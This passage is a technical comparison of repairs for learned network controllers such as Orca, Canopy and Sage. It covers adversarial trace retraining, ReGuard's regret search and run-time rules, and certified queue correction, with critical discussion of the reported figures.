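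The result on the trace aimed at LP fits the performance property better. Bandwidth on this trace repeatedly climbs and then falls, and each fall leaves some packets in the queue. After several cycles, delay passes LP's threshold and LP cuts its window sharply, even if capacity has already returned. Canopy's high-delay case would also forbid window growth at such moments, and Canopy's utilisation was furthest below Orca's on this trace.

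The figures for Orca are also inconsistent. For undisturbed Orca on the synthetic traces, Chen and colleagues report 81.4% utilisation and 4.3 ms of delay in the round-trip-time tests, but 94.1% and 14.2 ms in their retraining experiment. The first pair excludes the four of the 18 traces that the adversary trained on, but this can't explain the difference, because those four would need an average utilisation of 139% to bring the overall average up to 94.1%. On the recorded traces, the two sets of figures match. Perhaps the synthetic tests used different versions or settings of Orca. If the second pair is right, the two controllers had equal utilisation and Canopy's delay was 5 ms higher than Orca's, not 15 ms.

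### Retraining Orca on adversarial traces

Chen and colleagues also used their traces to improve Orca. They continued training from its existing weights with the same reward. Each time the trace changed, they chose an adversarial trace with probability p and an ordinary one otherwise. The results for p = 0.2 were as follows.

| | Orca before | Orca after |
|---|---|---|
| Trace aimed at Orca | 85.5%, 61.5 ms | 91.7%, 57.8 ms |
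| Synthetic traces | 94.1%, 14.2 ms | 95.1%, 21.0 ms |
| Recorded traces | 83.2%, 29.4 ms | 83.9%, 30.1 ms |

On the trace aimed at Orca, Canopy managed 86.7% utilisation with a delay of 69.0 ms, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the retrained Orca outperforms it. The comparison favours the retrained Orca because the adversary built this trace to exploit the original Orca's behaviour, and the retrained Orca, unlike Canopy, had trained on traces of the same kind. The retrained Orca may even have trained on this trace, since Chen and colleagues don't mention holding it out. They also didn't train a new adversary against the retrained Orca, which may have new weaknesses that the old trace doesn't expose. Even after retraining, Orca had lower utilisation and higher delay on this trace than plain Cubic.

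With the improvement, Orca's delay on the synthetic traces also rose by 48%, while its utilisation rose by one point. This brought it close to Canopy's 94.3% utilisation and 19.2 ms delay. Training on traces with sudden jumps in bandwidth may teach a controller to keep more packets waiting, so that it has data ready when capacity returns.

Retraining was also very sensitive to p.

| p | Random traces | Trace aimed at Orca |
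|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6%, 12.7 ms | 85.5%, 61.5 ms |
| 0.1 | 82.3%, 7.7 ms | 80.1%, 33.5 ms |
| 0.2 | 90.8%, 8.7 ms | 91.7%, 57.8 ms |
| 0.5 | 69.6%, 6.6 ms | 88.7%, 41.0 ms |
| 0.8 | 33.7%, 3.0 ms | 90.4%, 39.0 ms |
| 1 | 34.2%, 4.0 ms | 57.2%, 18.7 ms |

With p = 0.1, utilisation fell on both kinds of trace. With p = 1, Orca trained only on adversarial traces, yet did far worse on one than before. These irregular results suggest that luck in individual training runs plays a large part. Chen and colleagues chose p = 0.2 using results from the same trace they report as the test, so the 6-point gain is probably optimistic. They also report two different figures for p = 0.2 on the random traces, 90.8% and 94.7%, so the loss under ordinary conditions is either five points or one.

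### ReGuard's search for avoidable losses

CCLab's adversary gets the same reward for a trace that no controller could handle as for one that exposes a mistake. Hè and colleagues avoid this with ReGuard, a tool that searches for the largest shortfall from the best known result, called regret:

regret(e) = best reference score on e − tested controller's score on e

Here e is a sequence of network conditions. If the link fails completely, regret is low because every controller scores badly.

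For Sage, the congestion controller trained on data from hand-written ones, the reference is the best of BBR, Cubic and NewReno, an older loss-based controller. ReGuard runs all four at once on separate emulated links. A search agent, also trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the next conditions, and ReGuard applies them to every link at the same moment. The score at each step is

0.6 × share of capacity used + 0.25 × (minimum round-trip time / current round-trip time) − 0.15 × loss

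Hè and colleagues prove that the regret ReGuard finds is at least the largest possible regret minus ε and δ. Here ε is how far the search falls short of the best trace it could have found, and δ is how far the reference falls short of the best possible controller on the worst trace. If the search finds a regret of 0.5, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the largest regret is at most 0.65. But nobody knows ε or δ when the search uses reinforcement learning, so in practice the theorem gives no upper limit. The regret found is still a useful lower limit, so in this example the largest regret is at least 0.5.

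On the conditions ReGuard found, Sage scored 64% below the best reference on average, compared with 41% on conditions from a random search and under 2% on normal traces. Park, a learned controller that distributes jobs among servers, lost 43%. Hè and colleagues also found large losses, measured on a logarithmic scale, for the video controller Pensieve.

Sage's failure resembles Orca's collapse. When bandwidth fell from 150 to 5 Mbps, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 and took nine seconds to return to half the original size. BBR returned to half its own original window in 50 milliseconds. Sage's smaller window may have been partly justified, however. BBR's window averaged 1,097 packets over the first second after the drop, which a 5 Mbps link would need about 2.6 seconds to deliver. The score penalizes such queues lightly, since delay can lower it by at most 0.25, while unused capacity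 can lower it by 0.6.

### From failures to run-time rules

ReGuard then compares the failing controller's actions with those of the best reference under the same conditions. It labels each risky state "back off" or "push harder", and a rule-learning program looks for simple thresholds that pick out those states. Under one rule, Sage should push harder if loss has just surged while the round-trip time is still low and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth of its normal range. ReGuard changes Sage's action only when a rule applies, and then by a small fixed step.

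The first set of rules closed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park. For Sage, the rules also closed at least 90% of the gap on conditions found by two other search methods, so they work beyond ReGuard's traces.

Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controller and relearned the rules from all the failures found so far. Sage's average loss on newly found conditions fell from 64% to 15% and then to 4%, where it stayed in the third round. Chen and colleagues tested the retrained Orca by rerunning an old trace. Searching for new failures is a much better test, but it doesn't prove that larger losses don't exist.

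The rules are cheap to run, adding 0.6 to 0.9 milliseconds to each of Sage's decisions, which have to finish within 10 milliseconds.

They may cause trouble on shared links, which Hè and colleagues leave to future work. A shallow buffer overflows before it can add much delay, so several flows competing for one produce the high loss and low round-trip time that together trigger "push harder". If each flow ran protected Sage, all of them might speed up when they should slow down.

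### The case against retraining and against written properties

Hè and colleagues argue that retraining is the wrong way to fix rare failures. A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so an update that helps in one situation also changes behaviour in others. When they fine-tuned Sage on difficult conditions, it recovered only part of the lost throughput and got worse on normal traces. The retraining methods they tried increased Sage's gap on normal traces by as much as fifteenfold, while ReGuard's rules reduced it by a third.

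The results for Orca partly support the paper's argument, since most values of p badly damaged its performance on random traces, but the result at p = 0.2 shows that retraining can help without ruining ordinary performance. The fine-tuned Sage was also a fairly weak baseline. Sage learns from stored data, and it was fine-tuned on recordings of its own behaviour in the difficult conditions, which contain many mistakes and few good responses. Adding recordings of BBR on the same traces would have given retraining the same information that the rules received.

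They object that Canopy's properties don't carry over to other networking tasks, which is true of the two properties that Yang and colleagues tested. For example, a rule about queueing delay doesn't help in choosing video quality.

Yang and colleagues' method can carry over to other tasks even though the specific properties don't. They point out that a designer can supply any property about a controller's inputs and outputs, and can use another base controller or learning algorithm. For Pensieve, a designer could use the throughput property that Zangooei and colleagues checked. ReGuard also needs knowledge of each task, because someone has to choose the reference controllers, the score, the range of network conditions and the meaning of "push harder". For a new task with no good hand-written controllers, ReGuard would have nothing to compare against, but a designer might still be able to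 write a sensible property.

Regret has the advantage of measuring results over a whole run. Canopy's performance property allows a window fixed at 10 packets, which would have high regret on almost any fast link. Hè and colleagues haven't tested ReGuard on Canopy or Orca, so it isn't known whether training with a verifier leaves fewer avoidable failures for its search to find.

### Certified correction at the queue

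A shield, which overrides every unacceptable action, is a stronger run-time repair than ReGuard's rules. *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes one for equipment that divides a link's capacity among several queues. Any controller, learned or not, proposes how much to send from each queue, and a program called the certified operator carries out the closest action that satisfies all the limits.

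To keep a queue within its limit, the operator must remove at least

packets waiting + most packets that could arrive − limit

Suppose queue A has a limit of 100 packets and holds 70, and up to 50 more may arrive in the next interval. The operator must remove at least 20 to keep the queue within its limit. If the link can send 80 packets per interval and the controller proposes to send all 80 from queue B, the operator sends 20 from A and 60 from B instead. A second rule shrinks long queues by requiring the operator to remove more packets than can arrive. If the rule takes effect at 60 packets with a margin of 5, the operator must remove at least 55 from A.

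Bilal and colleagues prove that if every queue starts within its limit and the operator can satisfy the rules in every interval, no queue ever exceeds its limit. This property, called forward invariance, is easy to prove here because the operator directly controls how much leaves each queue, regardless of how good the proposal is.

A limit on queue length is a modest guarantee by itself. Dropped packets count as removed, so an ordinary 100-packet buffer enforces the same limit by discarding the excess. Limits that reserve a minimum share of capacity for important traffic are more valuable. In simulation, the operator barely affected reasonable controllers, but it restored throughput and greatly reduced tail delay when the controller deliberately starved some queues.

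The guarantee also depends on correct values for the largest possible arrivals, the current queue lengths, and the share of the requested service that the equipment delivers. One way to set the arrival limit is to add a margin to the 99th percentile of recent arrivals. Without a margin, arrivals would exceed the limit in about one interval in a hundred, or ten times a second with one-millisecond intervals. The operator flags those intervals, and the guarantee lapses for them. If the link is overloaded and no action satisfies the rules, the operator takes the action that comes closest and records the size of the violation.

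The operator can also pass an upper limit on its outgoing traffic to the next router, which uses it as an arrival limit. If traffic can circulate back to where it started, the limits depend on one another and settle only if any increase gets smaller each time around the loop. For example, if each of two routers passes on at most 80% of an increase, at most 64% of it comes back after one loop and 41% after two.

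The calculation takes about 0.04 milliseconds for 128 queues and 0.34 milliseconds for 512. Bilal and colleagues tested it only in a Python simulation.

A congestion controller like Canopy couldn't use this method directly, because it runs at the sender and lacks the information it would need about the queue, the link and other traffic. Sudden bandwidth changes like those in CCLab would also be hard for the operator to handle. If capacity falls sharply, the operator can keep a queue within its limit only by dropping packets.

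### Guarantees, costs and assumptions

| Repair | What it guarantees | Cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward (Canopy) | Nothing about the finished controller until someone verifies it, and then only single decisions | Almost five times Orca's training time | A written property captures good behaviour |
| Adversarial retraining | Nothing beyond the traces tested | Training an adversary, then more training; possibly longer queues | Future trouble resembles the adversary's traces |
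| ReGuard's rules | The gaps found are real, but larger ones may remain | A long search before use; under 1 ms per decision for Sage | Good reference controllers exist, and current measurements reveal risky states |
| Certified correction | Limits hold in every interval where the rules can be satisfied and the assumptions are true | Under 0.4 ms per interval; cautious actions or dropped packets | Correct bounds on arrivals, queues and service |

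Certified correction gives the strongest guarantee but needs the most information. It is realistic in a private data centre, where the operator controls the routers and can limit what each customer sends. A sender on the public Internet has to rely on the other three methods or on a fixed rule that limits its window.

Of these three approaches, ReGuard has the best evidence of reducing avoidable losses, because Hè and colleagues attacked the repaired controllers again. Canopy's advantage is that its verifier covers every delay in a stated range during training, while a ReGuard rule helps only in states similar to failures already found. Adversarial retraining has neither advantage, but it needs no written property or reference controllers. The case for it would be stronger if its gains persisted against a new adversary and across several repeated training runs.

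A designer could combine these repairs, but the order matters. Canopy's certificates cover the window that the neural network and Cubic produce together. If a ReGuard rule then enlarged the window while delay was high, the executed decision could violate the property even though the verifier had certified the original one. The designer could avoid this by applying the property's limit after every other correction. Alternatively, the verifier could widen the computed output range by the size of ReGuard's step, which would keep the certificates valid but make them harder to obtain.
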